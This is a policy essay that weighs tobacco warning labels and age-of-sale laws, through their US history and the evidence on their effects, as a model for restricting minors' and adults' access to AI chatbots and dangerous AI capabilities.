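# Tobacco warning labels and limits on sales to minors as a model for restricting access to AI

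## What labels and age limits are meant to do

Warning labels and age limits are among the best-known rules on cigarettes. A 1965 Act of Congress required the first health warning on American packs, and all 50 states prohibit shops from selling tobacco to people under a set age. Since 2025, US legislators have proposed both measures for artificial intelligence (AI), mainly for chatbots. According to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, there were nearly 100 state bills on chatbots as of August 2026, besides several in Congress. Almost all would require companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human or to warn them about spending too long on the platform, and some would bar minors from using chatbots.

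The proposal examined here calls for warnings on AI products now and limits on who may use them later. This is the label-first sequence, in which regulation begins with labels and moves to sales limits as evidence grows, as tobacco regulation supposedly did. Starting with labels is appealing because they cost little, forbid nothing, and allow time for research. Not everyone who wants restrictions accepts this order. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), a commentary from another think tank, models its approach on the regulation of medicines and medical devices and supports barring minors from AI companions.

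"Access to AI" covers both minors' use of chatbots and adults' use of models with dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws that attackers can use to break into computers. Companies already limit adults' use of such models, on grounds other than age. In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offered its new model GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Its rival Anthropic blocks most cybersecurity work in the models it sells to the public. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of wider access for security professionals who qualify.

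### The rules and the products they cover

A warning label is a legally required message telling users that a product may cause harm. A disclosure notice is a legally required statement of fact, such as "you are talking to an AI", that makes no claim about harm. Researchers often treat warnings as a type of disclosure, as Andrews (2011) does in *Warnings and Disclosures*, a chapter in a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration. Distinguishing the two helps when judging AI laws, because a notice can fully achieve its purpose even if nobody uses the product less.

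The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, requires both a notice and a warning. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give notice that it is "artificially generated and not human". The operator must also give users a mild warning that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must repeat the notice and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours.

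A companion chatbot is an AI system that simulates a continuing human-like relationship with its user. California's law defines the category by capability, covering systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations. It excludes customer-service bots, most video-game characters and simple voice-controlled speakers. The *GUARD Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Josh Hawley, instead defines the category by behavior. It covers systems that simulate a sustained relationship and either express affection or draw out emotional disclosures, as well as systems that keep up a persona and pose as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. A general assistant with a good memory could fall under California's wording without ever expressing affection. The definition affects how many people a rule covers, and ITIF objects that some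 bills about "companions" would cover ChatGPT and even Apple's Siri.

A mandatory warning label is a form of compelled speech, which is speech that the government forces a private party to make. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits compelled speech, so a company that objects to a label can ask a court to strike it down. A company would find much more to dispute in the label "This product harms children" than in "This is not a human."

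Preemption occurs when a higher level of government overrides state or local law. A federal rule can be a ceiling, which overrides stricter state rules, or a floor, which lets them stand. The GUARD Act would be a floor, since it would leave in place any state law that protects chatbot users at least as well. If Congress instead required a weak national label and made it a ceiling, states could lose the power to take the next step in the label-first sequence.

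### What has to happen for a label to work

A label informs buyers but leaves the choice to them. Nobody checks anything or refuses a sale, so a label can work only by influencing the buyer's decision. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes this process as a series of stages. The warning must reach buyers, who must notice it, understand it, reconcile it with their existing attitudes and beliefs, and be motivated enough to act on it. According to *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, a failure at any stage can stop the process.

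Losses compound along such a chain. Suppose that nine in ten buyers get past each of the four links. Then about 66 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) act on the label. If only half get past each link, about 6 percent do. These rates are invented, but they show why a label that does fairly well at every stage can still change few people's behavior.

Whether people notice a warning depends heavily on where it is placed. Wogalter and colleagues advise putting it close to the hazard in both time and space, and cite an experiment in which 98 percent of participants noticed a warning fixed to the filing cabinet they were using. ITIF argues that most users ignore warning labels, and expects people to dismiss chatbot warnings unread, as they do cookie banners. Andrews lists the belief that people often ignore warnings among the common misperceptions, and cites a pooled analysis of 15 studies in which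 warnings made behaviour safer. But Andrews also says that people become insensitive to a warning after repeated exposure, especially when no harm follows immediately, so the two sources disagree less than they first appear to. Warnings can work when they are designed for their audience, but an identical line of text at the top of every conversation is unlikely to.

Whether people understand a warning depends on what it says. According to Wogalter and colleagues, a full warning has a signal word such as "danger", names the hazard, states the consequences and tells the reader how to avoid them. The sentence about "some minors" that California's SB 243 requires need not include any of these, so a parent who reads it learns only that there may be a problem for some minors. Under American standards, 85 percent of the general population should understand a safety symbol, but SB 243 sets no test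 of comprehension. Andrews cautions that children are among the readers most likely to misunderstand a warning.

The people who most need a warning tend to believe it less. Andrews reports that frequent drinkers are likely to know the warnings on alcohol but find them less believable than occasional drinkers and abstainers do. *Perceptions of novel warnings compared with current warning on tobacco packs*, a survey of 1,756 college students in southern India, found the same pattern before adjustment for other factors: students who had used tobacco were more aware of the pack warnings than those who never had, and less inclined to believe them. Some smokers may not see the warning at all when they buy. About three-quarters of the current smokers in the survey usually bought loose cigarettes or bidis, a cheap hand-rolled smoke, and a cigarette sold singly comes without the pack that carries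 the warning.

Even when every step between seeing a warning and trying to quit holds, the overall effect can be small. *How the New European Union's (Pictorial) Tobacco Health Warnings Influence Quit Attempts* followed 1,017 Dutch smokers from 2016 to 2017, as new picture warnings were being introduced. Smokers who found the warnings more salient worried more about their health, those who worried more had a stronger intention to quit, and intention predicted attempts. Each step has a coefficient, the number of standard deviations by which the later variable moves when the earlier one rises by one standard deviation. The three coefficients are 0.301, 0.304 and 0.336, and their product is about 0.03. Adding parallel routes through attitudes to quitting and through social norms brings the total to about 0.07. Smokers who already want to stop may also look harder at the pack, so even this total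 could overstate the label's effect. A small effect can still be worthwhile when the labels cost very little and reach nearly every smoker.

The chain also assumes that users would rather avoid the harm, as most smokers would, and presumably most teenagers who confide in a chatbot. But somebody who wants a model in order to break into a hospital's network intends the harm, which falls on other people. A warning that this user notices, understands and believes would, if anything, make the model more attractive. Labels are therefore almost useless for restricting adults' access to dangerous abilities, and the useful tobacco evidence is about refusing supply.

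### What has to happen for an age limit to work

An age-of-sale law forbids sellers to supply a product to people under a set age, which takes the choice away from that group. The Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Implications of Raising the Minimum Age of Legal Access* (2015), written by an expert committee that advised the US government, notes that American tobacco laws concentrate on shops and put little or no emphasis on punishing young users. The GUARD Act likewise sets a penalty of up to $250,000 per violation for the company and none for the minor. An age rule can also apply to particular features of a product, as in New York's chatbot law of October 2026, which The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026) describes.

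An age limit keeps tobacco from a minor only if the seller checks the buyer's age and refuses the sale, and the minor has no other source.

Governments test sellers with compliance checks, in which an underage or young-looking buyer tries to obtain the product under official supervision. *Compliance Checks Decrease Cigarette Sales Rates to Pseudo-Underaged Mystery Shoppers*, for example, used buyers who only looked too young. The Institute of Medicine reports that sellers supplied the underage buyer in 9.6 percent of random inspections across the United States in 2013. Even at that rate, if each shop's chance of selling were independent, a teenager who tried ten shops would have about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.904¹⁰) of succeeding at least once, and would then know where to go next time. DiFranza, Savageau and Fletcher (2009), in *Enforcement of underage sales laws as a predictor of daily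 smoking*, call these checks a poor measure of what real underage smokers can buy, and add that states had used 14 different procedures that might make compliance look better than it was.

Compliance checks do not measure the remaining link, which is supply through social sources, meaning friends, relatives or strangers who pass a restricted product to a minor. The Institute of Medicine found that underage tobacco users rely mainly on friends and relatives. DiFranza and colleagues cite a figure that only 1 percent of young people buy their first cigarette themselves. Among minors, daily smokers do most of the buying and pass some cigarettes on to others, while beginners ask friends for them. An age limit therefore directly affects those who already smoke every day and only indirectly affects those about to start. The results of the DiFranza study fit this account, since better compliance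 by shops was associated with less daily smoking among tenth-graders but not significantly with whether they had ever tried tobacco.

Online, the check requires age assurance, which is any method of establishing a user's age, such as checking documents, estimating age from a photograph of the face, or inferring it from behaviour. The GUARD Act would not let a company rely on a typed birth date alone. A child can still borrow a parent's account, which makes the parent a social source, perhaps unknowingly. Anyone can also download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's servers. Like a loose cigarette, such a model can reach a child without a warning label or an age check.

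Vetting adults before giving them access to dangerous AI abilities follows the same steps as an age limit, except that the supplier checks who the customer is and what they want the model for. The supplier then has to refuse the wrong customers and hope that they can't get a comparable model elsewhere. An age limit keeps most of its benefit even if a teenager gets a cigarette from a cousin, but a single failure matters more with AI because one attacker with a capable model may do the very damage the restriction exists to prevent.

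### Three questions for the tobacco record

People who cite tobacco as a precedent usually treat three separate questions as one. One question is whether warning labels came before age limits, which the dates of statutes can settle. If legislatures banned sales to minors before anyone required a label, tobacco gives no precedent for delaying age limits until after labels, although either measure might still be a good one.

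It is harder to establish whether the tools worked. By the Institute of Medicine's figures, smoking among American adults fell from around 42 percent in 1964 to around 18 percent half a century later, but labels and age limits were not the only things that changed. DiFranza and colleagues point out that between 1997 and 2003, while states were enforcing the age of sale more strictly, cigarette prices also rose, states began to restrict smoking indoors and a national media campaign started. Studies have to separate the effects of these changes, and they do not always agree. *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects of government tobacco control* found no consistent effect of youth-access rules on smoking, and concluded that any effect seems to depend on robust enforcement. It helps to examine the links one by one, because a tool that failed for lack of enforcement needs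 a different remedy from one that failed because older friends shared their cigarettes.

A tool that worked on cigarettes could still fail on chatbots if they lack the features that made it work. A cigarette pack has a fixed surface that the smoker handles many times a day, while a chatbot's maker can change what appears on the screen at any time. Smokers must also face a clerk each time they buy more, whereas a chatbot user needs to open an account only once. The GUARD Act would add some repetition by making companies re-verify accounts periodically. A warning also needs evidence that its readers will accept. Research on cancer and lung disease provides that evidence for cigarettes, but ITIF argues that research on chatbots has shown no harm to health on a similar scale.

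## The first bans on selling tobacco to minors, 1880s to 1963

US laws restricted tobacco sales to minors before they required warning labels. New Jersey banned sales to children under 16 in 1883, 82 years before Congress required a warning on cigarette packs. By the end of 1920, all but two of the 48 states had some kind of age limit on cigarette sales. These dates come from *Minimum Ages of Legal Access for Tobacco in the United States* (Apollonio and Glantz, 2016), a history based on old newspapers and the tobacco industry's internal documents.

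### Why states acted in the 1880s

Cigarettes were then fairly new and had suddenly become cheap. James Bonsack patented a rolling machine in 1881, and by the late 1880s it made cigarettes 40 times as fast as a skilled worker could by hand, according to *A Historical Review of Efforts to Reduce Smoking in the United States*, a chapter of a Surgeon General's report on tobacco. Americans smoked 500 million cigarettes in 1880 and four billion in 1895, according to the history blog In the Past Lane (2012). Shops could sell cigarettes one at a time, and legislators feared that cigarettes would appeal especially to children.

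Cigarettes were also easier for children to smoke than cigars or pipes. The Institute of Medicine's *Growing up Tobacco Free* (1994) quotes a 1907 court's observation that "agonies of nausea" had usually kept people from taking up tobacco until they were reasonably mature. For this reason, many states set a lower minimum age for cigars, pipes and snuff than for cigarettes, or none at all.

Campaigners for the laws worried more about morals than health, according to the historian Cassandra Tate's *Antismoking Movement Before 1950*. They thought cigarettes led to alcohol and other drugs, and from there to gambling, prostitution and crime. One writer predicted in 1892 that a boy who smoked at seven would drink whiskey at 14 and go on to morphine and cocaine. Some of the arguments were medical. Opponents called cigarettes "coffin nails", and the health reformer John Harvey Kellogg blamed tobacco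 for heart disease. Prejudice also played a part, since many of the first Americans to smoke machine-made cigarettes were immigrants from southern and eastern Europe, whose habits middle-class reformers distrusted.

Kellogg was right about heart disease, but nobody could have demonstrated it in 1883. Statistical studies linking smoking to cancer began to appear only in the late 1920s, so the first legislators to limit tobacco sales acted without strong evidence.

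### How far the laws spread

The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, best known for its campaign against alcohol, lobbied for many of these laws. New York set a minimum purchase age of 16 in 1886, though a younger child with a parent's written order could still buy tobacco. Connecticut, Michigan and Oregon followed in 1889. Apollonio and Glantz count 26 states and territories that, by 1890, banned either selling cigarettes to minors or minors' use of them. The Surgeon General counts 23 states with sales laws, a narrower category.

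The dates for individual states are less certain. Apollonio and Glantz name Ohio and Rhode Island as the last holdouts, in 1939, whereas the Surgeon General names Texas as the only state without a law in 1940. *Ohio's Tobacco Law*, a notice from 1896, reports that Ohio's legislature had already unanimously passed a measure against tobacco sales to minors. *History of Tobacco Regulation*, written for the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse in the early 1970s, dates almost all of the minors' laws to between 1916 and 1920. That is hard to reconcile with the two counts for 1890, unless it refers to later laws that replaced the originals. Even 1920 is 45 years before the first label, so the disagreement doesn't affect the order of events.

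In 1890 the minimum age for buying tobacco ranged from 14 to 24, depending on the law. By the end of 1920 at least 14 states had set it at 21, and eight more barred sales to "minors" without defining the word. Apollonio and Glantz say that half of the states had a limit of at least 21 by then, but the total comes close to half only if all eight undefined laws are included. Without those laws, it is 14 of 48 states, or a little under a third.

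Some states changed their minimum age for buying tobacco more than once. Illinois lowered its age from 18 to 16 in 1920 and raised it again in 1964, while Iowa raised its age from 16 to 21 in 1934 and later lowered it to 18. California raised its age from 16 to 18 in 1911. It also stopped shops from selling to young people who brought a note from a parent or doctor, a practice that the *Los Angeles Times* suspected had encouraged forgery.

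### The bans on selling cigarettes to anyone

Many states considered banning cigarettes for adults as well, and Tate lists 15 that did so between 1893 and 1921, starting with Washington. A few of these laws hardly took effect. A court struck down the Illinois ban of 1907 within six months, and Idaho's legislature passed and repealed its ban in a single session in 1921. North Dakota's ban, however, lasted 30 years. In *Austin v. Tennessee* (1900), the US Supreme Court upheld the states' power to pass such bans.

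Alston, Dupre and Nonnenmacher argue in *Social Reformers and Regulation* (2000) that the reformers won where they faced little opposition, either because few people smoked or because the state had no cigarette industry jobs to lose. If so, the bans passed most easily in states where they did the least to reduce smoking.

Sellers found ways around the cigarette bans. Some charged a high price for matches and gave the cigarettes away, and others sold the papers and tobacco separately. Kansas merchants ignored the law, according to the Kansas Historical Society, although *Anti Cigarette Law* (1927), a cable in the New Zealand newspaper Press, described the same ban as "rigorously enforced". In Utah, the police largely didn't enforce the 1921 ban until early 1923, when they arrested several well-known citizens, including four businessmen who were smoking after-dinner cigars in a Salt Lake City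 café. A crowd then packed a theater to condemn the law, according to *The Cigarette Ban of the 1920s Caused an Uproar* (Reeve, 1995). The legislature repealed it that year.

The First World War did the most damage to the movement. When the United States entered the war in 1917, eight states still prohibited cigarette sales to adults. Congress then had the War Department put cigarettes in soldiers' rations, and groups that had campaigned against smoking, such as the Salvation Army, helped hand them out. After the war, veterans' groups called the bans unpatriotic. States also needed money, because national Prohibition had ended their income from taxing and licensing alcohol, and Tate considers this a more important cause of repeal than the tobacco industry's lobbying. North Dakota, Iowa and Kansas all introduced cigarette taxes and licence fees when they legalized sales. Kansas was the last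 state to legalize them, in 1927, which left only the laws on minors.

Despite the evasion, the bans may have kept some young people from smoking. *Early Cigarette Prohibition During War and Peace* (Fung, Hoehn-Velasco and Pesko, 2025) used a 1950s survey of veterans to work out when the men had started smoking, then compared the change in states that repealed a ban with the change over the same years in states that did not. Repeal increased the number who started before age 20, and the number who started before 25, by over 13 percent. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because the survey could reach only veterans who had lived into the 1950s and relied on their memories of events decades earlier. The rise came while most states kept their age limits, which suggests either that those limits weren't stopping many teenagers or that much of the increase was among people just old enough to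 buy.

### Why the laws on minors had little force

Most evidence of how many minors smoked in the early decades is anecdotal. The *Los Angeles Times* wrote in 1900 that almost every tobacconist in the city broke the age law at least a dozen times a day. In 1908 it reported that children of five could be seen smoking "contentedly". The paper was campaigning on the subject and may have exaggerated, but the Institute of Medicine's 1994 report also concludes that states largely failed to enforce these laws.

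One reason is that nobody had the job of enforcing the bans. New York's legislators expected the temperance union to help, and it tried. By 1890 its members had seen so many evasions that they persuaded the state to punish boys who smoked in public, as well as the shops that supplied them. But volunteers could not inspect or fine shops, and the police had more serious crimes to deal with.

A shopkeeper caught selling tobacco to a minor usually faced a fine of no more than $100, if any. States licensed tobacco sellers mainly to collect taxes, and as late as 1988 only four could revoke a license for selling to minors. In 1990 the federal health department drafted a model state law that included a designated enforcement agency, licenses that the state could suspend, and fines that rose with each offense. These measures are common in alcohol regulation, but most tobacco laws had lacked them for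 a century.

Vending machines made the problem worse because no clerk saw the buyer. MEL Magazine dates the first automatic cigarette machine to 1926. A federal court confirmed in 1937 that local governments could ban the machines. But the machines were still so common in the early 1970s that the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse doubted the age laws did much good "in the day of the cigarette machine".

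Some legislatures repealed their bans. Louisiana did so in 1942 because its law was unclear and had not been enforced. Wisconsin followed in 1955, reasoning that an unenforced law taught people to disrespect authority. Neither state seems to have seriously tried to enforce its ban first, so the repeals are poor evidence that an age limit could not work.

### The industry and the lower age limits of the 1950s

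Cigarette companies had fought tobacco laws from the beginning. Between 1890 and 1911 the American Tobacco Company challenged the general bans in court and recruited railroads, newspapers and retailers to lobby against them. It also had a reputation for bribery. Just before the vote that passed Indiana's ban, a legislator held up an envelope that he said a tobacco lobbyist had given him, and five $20 bills fell out.

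By the 1950s tobacco companies were seeking young customers. In 1952 a lobbyist suggested that R.J. Reynolds supply shops with branded signs saying that they did not sell to minors. The company refused because it wanted to avoid "antagonizing" young people who would eventually become customers. A 1961 marketing plan for one of Lorillard's brands described people aged 15 to 24 as its "new market", although several states still had a minimum age of 21.

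Between 1954 and 1963, ten states lowered their minimum age for buying tobacco from 21 to 18, or 19 in Utah. Maryland and Oregon temporarily removed their limits. By 1963 only five states still set the age at 21, and four others had laws that referred vaguely to "minors". Attempts to restore the limit of 21 in Massachusetts and Oregon failed that year.

Apollonio and Glantz blame industry lobbying for the decline. They show convincingly that the companies wanted young smokers, but they have little direct evidence about the changes of the 1950s. The lobbyists' reports they found from 1959 and 1963 mention the proposals without comment. Clearer documents come from later years. In 1969, for example, American Tobacco reported that the industry did not oppose a minimum age of 18 but actively resisted any return to 21. Legislators themselves said the lower limits would make stricter enforcement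 possible, the same argument earlier reformers had used for higher limits.

In a 1962 Gallup poll, 56 percent of Americans wanted to make it illegal for people under 16 to smoke, and support for banning sales to them was stronger. These results do not show whether the public preferred a minimum age of 18 or 21, because a voter who held both views could have accepted either.

Three major studies in 1950 strengthened the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, yet over the next 13 years states made it easier for young people to buy cigarettes. When federal warning labels came soon afterwards, age limits were weaker than they had been a generation earlier.

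### How the order came to look reversed

Linder (2024), in *Inherently Bad, and Bad Only*, a history of state cigarette regulation, calls the passage of the early anti-cigarette laws "widely forgotten". The tobacco industry encouraged this. When health groups sought higher age limits in the late twentieth century, industry representatives argued that any increase would be unprecedented, even though their own records showed that many states had once set the age at 21.

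The label-first sequence describes the enforcement of age limits more accurately than their passage. Federal inspectors reported in 1990, 25 years after Congress passed the labelling law, that no state was effectively enforcing its age limit. Congress did not make part of each state's federal funding for drug and alcohol programs depend on enforcement until the Synar Amendment of 1992. Tobacco is therefore a precedent for enforcing age limits after labels, but the delay came from neglect and industry resistance, and no legislature had planned it as a way to gather evidence.

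## The first cigarette warnings, 1964 to 1992

In the 1950s, while several states were lowering the age for buying cigarettes, medical researchers showed that smoking causes lung cancer. The first federal warning label appeared on packs in 1966. It was weaker than the warning regulators had ordered in 1964, and Congress combined it with rules that protected tobacco companies.

### From the cancer studies to the first rule

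Two of the most important studies appeared in 1950. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, asked hospital patients about their smoking. Both teams found more heavy smokers among the patients with lung cancer than among those with other illnesses. Because people with cancer might remember their habits differently, Doll and Hill next surveyed about 40,000 British doctors on how much they smoked, then tracked deaths among them. By 1954, early results from that study and from another of nearly 190,000 American men showed more deaths from lung cancer among smokers.

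The companies responded by trying to make the science look unsettled. In 1954 the six major American manufacturers set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which offered well-paid work to scientists willing to cast doubt on the evidence. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* describes the strategy as "endless research, not action". The committee's successor operated until the late 1990s, when state attorneys general forced it to close. The label-first sequence is vulnerable to this tactic. If each new restriction has to wait for better evidence, a company can gain years of sales by paying for research that keeps the question open.

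Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, was challenging cigarette companies' health claims. Time's *New Rules for Cigarettes* explained that the FTC made little progress because by the time it could order a company to drop one claim, the company had usually moved on to another. In 1955, after a year of talks with the industry, the FTC adopted general guidelines for cigarette advertising. The guidelines limited what companies could claim but did not require them to mention any danger.

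In 1962 Luther Terry, the US Surgeon General and the government's leading spokesman on public health, convened a committee of ten experts, five of whom smoked. Their report, released on January 11, 1964, named smoking as the chief cause of lung cancer in men and the most important cause of chronic bronchitis, according to PBS's *This surgeon general's famous report alerted Americans to the deadly dangers*. It also found that smokers were 70 percent more likely than nonsmokers to die of a heart attack. The committee concluded that the hazard warranted "appropriate remedial action".

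The FTC proposed a rule 11 days later. The final version, issued that June, required every pack and advertisement to state clearly that smoking is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases. Companies could choose their own wording. The FTC's legal argument was that advertising the pleasures of smoking without mentioning the risk to life was deceptive. These details come from *Smoking Control Policies*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1989 report.

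In 1964, nine manufacturers adopted a voluntary Cigarette Advertising Code. *Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius, 1966) begins its account of the code with the "Great Smoking Scare" of 1953. The FTC planned to enforce its own rule on packs from January 1965 and on advertisements from that July. At Congress's request, it delayed enforcement on packs by six months, and Congress used the time to write a different law.

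### What the industry gained in 1965

President Johnson signed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act on July 27, 1965, and the FTC withdrew its rule the next day. From January 1966 every pack had to carry the sentence "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health."

According to a history in the online Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, the industry had brought physicians to testify that there was no real evidence of harm. Every pack would now carry a health warning, which was a concession of sorts. But the warning mentioned neither cancer nor death, both of which the FTC's rule had required. The words "may be" also suggested doubt, although the Surgeon General's committee had already concluded that smoking was harmful.

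The industry gained more from the rest of the Act. Until July 1969, no state or federal body could require a health warning in cigarette advertisements. Companies were then spending about two-thirds of their advertising money on television, so their main form of advertising carried no warning. The Act also permanently prohibited any other required health statement on the pack. Several states had begun to regulate cigarette labels and advertising themselves, but they could no longer require any health statement on packs beyond the mild federal one. Some proposals would now limit state AI laws in a similar way.

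The historian Stephen Mihm (2024) used this episode in *Cigarette Labels?* to argue against putting warnings on social media. The full column, which the Butler Eagle in Pennsylvania ran as *Social media labels would be worse than cigarette labels*, draws on the work of the historian Allan Brandt. According to Brandt, the tobacco companies' lawyers saw that some government action was coming and steered it towards Congress, where the industry had allies. Lobbyists then worked with those allies on the label's wording.

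Mihm's column says that the Act gave the industry everything it wanted and barred the FTC from any oversight of cigarette makers. The second claim is wrong, because the Act expressly preserved the FTC's power to act against deceptive advertising. The Act also required the FTC to report to Congress every year on how well the label was working. In its first report, in 1967, the FTC asked for a stronger warning.

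### The warnings of 1969 and 1984

The FTC wanted the new warning to mention death and cancer, and to appear in advertisements as well as on packs. In May 1969, shortly before the ban on advertising warnings ran out, it proposed a rule under which the warning would also have named heart disease, bronchitis and emphysema. Meanwhile, the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, was considering a ban on cigarette commercials, and the California Senate voted that June to ban cigarette advertising in print as well as on the air.

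Congress again passed something milder than the FTC had proposed. Under the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, packs sold from November 1970 carried the word "Warning" and the sentence "The Surgeon General Has Determined That Cigarette Smoking Is Dangerous to Your Health." The new label replaced "may be hazardous" with "is dangerous" but still named no disease. It also attributed the judgment to the Surgeon General, so the companies did not have to call smoking dangerous themselves.

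The same Act banned cigarette commercials on television and radio from January 1971, and it let the FTC regulate print advertisements again from that July. When the FTC announced that it would file complaints against companies whose advertisements had no warning, the companies negotiated, and in March 1972 they agreed to print the pack warning in their advertisements. This was nearly eight years after the FTC had first ordered it. But the government went back to court in 1975, alleging that some advertisements still had no warning and that the lettering on billboards was too small. That case ended in 1981 with judgments against all six major companies.

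The Comprehensive Smoking Education Act of 1984 replaced the single-sentence warning with four warnings, which companies had to use in rotation from October 1985. Each began with the words "Surgeon General's Warning." One named specific diseases, which the earlier warning had not done: "Smoking Causes Lung Cancer, Heart Disease, Emphysema, and May Complicate Pregnancy." Another told pregnant women that smoking could injure the fetus or cause the baby to be born early or underweight. The other two were "Quitting Smoking Now Greatly Reduces Serious Risks to Your Health" and "Cigarette Smoke Contains Carbon Monoxide."

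Congress had now acknowledged that smoking causes specific diseases, 20 years after the Surgeon General's committee did. But the sentence about carbon monoxide is closer to a disclosure than a warning, and will worry only readers who already know what the gas does. None of the four warnings mentioned death or addiction. In 1988 the Surgeon General recommended a warning that tobacco is addictive, and a senator introduced a bill to require one, but Congress had not passed it by that November.

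Blunter labels were possible at the time. Ireland already required the warning "Smokers Die Young" on packs, Sweden rotated 16 different warnings, and Iceland had used pictures since 1985.

### Whether people read the small text

In 1981 the FTC's staff sent Congress a report on the warning in use since 1970. They judged that it was no longer effective, because people had seen it so often that it was "worn out" and because it listed no specific risks. The Michigan Daily's *Cancer warning 'worn out'* (1981) reported that fewer than 3 percent of adults who saw the warnings on packs and advertisements read them.

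In a 1978 test of 24 magazines, 2.4 percent of the adults who saw a cigarette advertisement read the warning in it. The industry's own research found similar results. In a 1978 study of seven Kool advertisements, carried out for the manufacturer, only 2.4 percent of people read the whole warning, and the average time spent looking at it was less than three-tenths of a second. In a 1976 test for Liggett and Myers, nobody read all of it. These figures are for advertisements. *Smoking Control Policies* found little information about how many people noticed the warning on packs, which smokers handle far more often than they look at any one advertisement.

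The staff also used surveys, which showed that about 20 percent of Americans did not know that smoking causes cancer, and 30 percent did not know of its connection with heart disease. Nearly half of women did not know that smoking during pregnancy raises the risk of stillbirth and miscarriage. Among smokers, 41 percent did not know that smoking shortens the life of a typical 30-year-old man. A label that said only "dangerous to your health" could not have taught people any of these facts.

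The four new warnings did somewhat better. Nine months after they appeared, a Lieberman Research survey of 1,025 adults found that 64 percent of respondents and 77 percent of smokers remembered seeing at least one on a pack. Some of this was probably guesswork, since 10 percent claimed to remember a warning the researchers had made up. Wording also seemed to matter. About 76 percent thought the warning naming lung cancer and heart disease was effective in convincing people that smoking is harmful, compared with 56 percent for the old label and 40 percent for the carbon monoxide warning. However, these are opinions about what would persuade people, and nobody checked whether the respondents smoked less.

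The new warnings were still easy to miss in advertisements. When researchers tracked the eyes of 61 adolescents looking at magazine advertisements, over 40 percent never looked at the warning, and another 20 percent looked without reading it. Davis and Kendrick studied 78 billboards and 100 taxis and found that a passing driver could read the warning on about half of the street billboards but only 5 percent of the highway ones. Even someone standing still could not read the warnings on the taxis, though the brand name was legible on almost all the billboards and taxis.

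Figures for tar and nicotine may have influenced buyers more than the warnings did. From 1971 all the manufacturers disclosed these figures in their advertisements, under a voluntary plan that headed off an FTC rule. Cigarettes with 15 milligrams of tar or less grew from 2 percent of the market in 1967 to 56 percent in 1981, although heavy advertising of those brands also helped. But the figures could mislead smokers. In 1983 the FTC determined that its tests may have "significantly underestimated" what smokers took in from certain low-tar brands, and there was no clear evidence that switching to such brands brought substantial health benefits. Some smokers may have switched brands instead of quitting.

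As late as 1989, no controlled study had measured how the American warnings affected knowledge or smoking. Every smoker in the country got the same label at the same time, so there was no comparison group. News coverage and health campaigns were also changing, and taxes were rising. The low reading rates make a large effect from the warnings in advertisements unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence about the label on the pack.

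### Whether smoking reached new highs

Mihm writes that "rates of smoking" dipped after the 1964 report and then, a year after the 1965 Act, reached "new all-time highs". This can be checked against the manufacturers' sales figures, some of which the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse also published. The last column of the table divides total sales by the number of Americans aged 18 and over, including those in the armed forces overseas.

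| Year | Cigarettes sold (billions) | Cigarettes sold per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 516.5 | 4,286 |
| 1964 | 505.0 | 4,143 |
| 1965 | 521.1 | 4,196 |
| 1966 | 529.9 | 4,197 |
| 1970 | 534.2 | 3,969 |
| 1973 | 584.7 | 4,112 |
| 1981 | 636.5 | 3,818 |
| 1996 | 484.1 | 2,467 |

The column's claim fits total sales but not sales per adult, which is what a "rate" of smoking ought to mean. Total sales passed their 1963 level in 1965, before any pack carried the label, rose again in 1966, and continued to grow, with a few interruptions, until 1981. But between 1963 and 1966 the number of adults rose by almost 5 percent, while sales rose by less than 3 percent. Sales per adult in 1966 were therefore about 2 percent below the 1963 figure, and they never returned to it.

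The figures don't show that the label reduced smoking, either. In 1966, its first year, sales per adult rose by one cigarette. After stronger wording appeared in November 1970, sales per adult rose for three years. Changes in broadcasting may explain some of that. In the late 1960s federal regulators made stations that ran cigarette commercials carry antismoking messages too, and sales per adult fell by about 5 percent between 1967 and 1970. When the commercials went off the air in 1971, stations no longer had to carry the antismoking messages.

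### The case for a lasting change in belief

Public health researchers tend to see 1964 as the start of a long decline in smoking. "It was the beginning," Kenneth Warner of the University of Michigan told the reporter Mike Stobbe 50 years later. On this view, the first year or two is too soon to judge the effect. The Surgeon General's report officially answered the disputed question of whether smoking was harmful, the label repeated the answer on every pack, and people who believed it were more willing to accept the advertising bans, taxes and smoking restrictions that followed.

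A good deal of evidence supports this. Half of American men smoked in 1965, but only 32 percent did in 1987. By then, nearly half of all living adults who had ever smoked had quit. The FTC's finding that 20 percent of Americans did not know that smoking causes cancer also means that about 80 percent did. The decline in smoking has continued. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023), the major manufacturers sold 173.5 billion cigarettes that year, little more than a quarter of the 1981 total.

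There is stronger evidence that the report reduced smoking than that the label did. Sales per adult fell by more than 3 percent in 1964, when the report was front-page news and no pack carried a warning. There was no similar fall when the label arrived. Public knowledge of the risks did grow after 1966, but most researchers concluded that they could not separate the label's contribution from that of everything else people were hearing. The label may have helped remind people of the risks, or it may have done little more than repeat, in weaker terms, what most smokers had already heard.

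### The label as a defense in court

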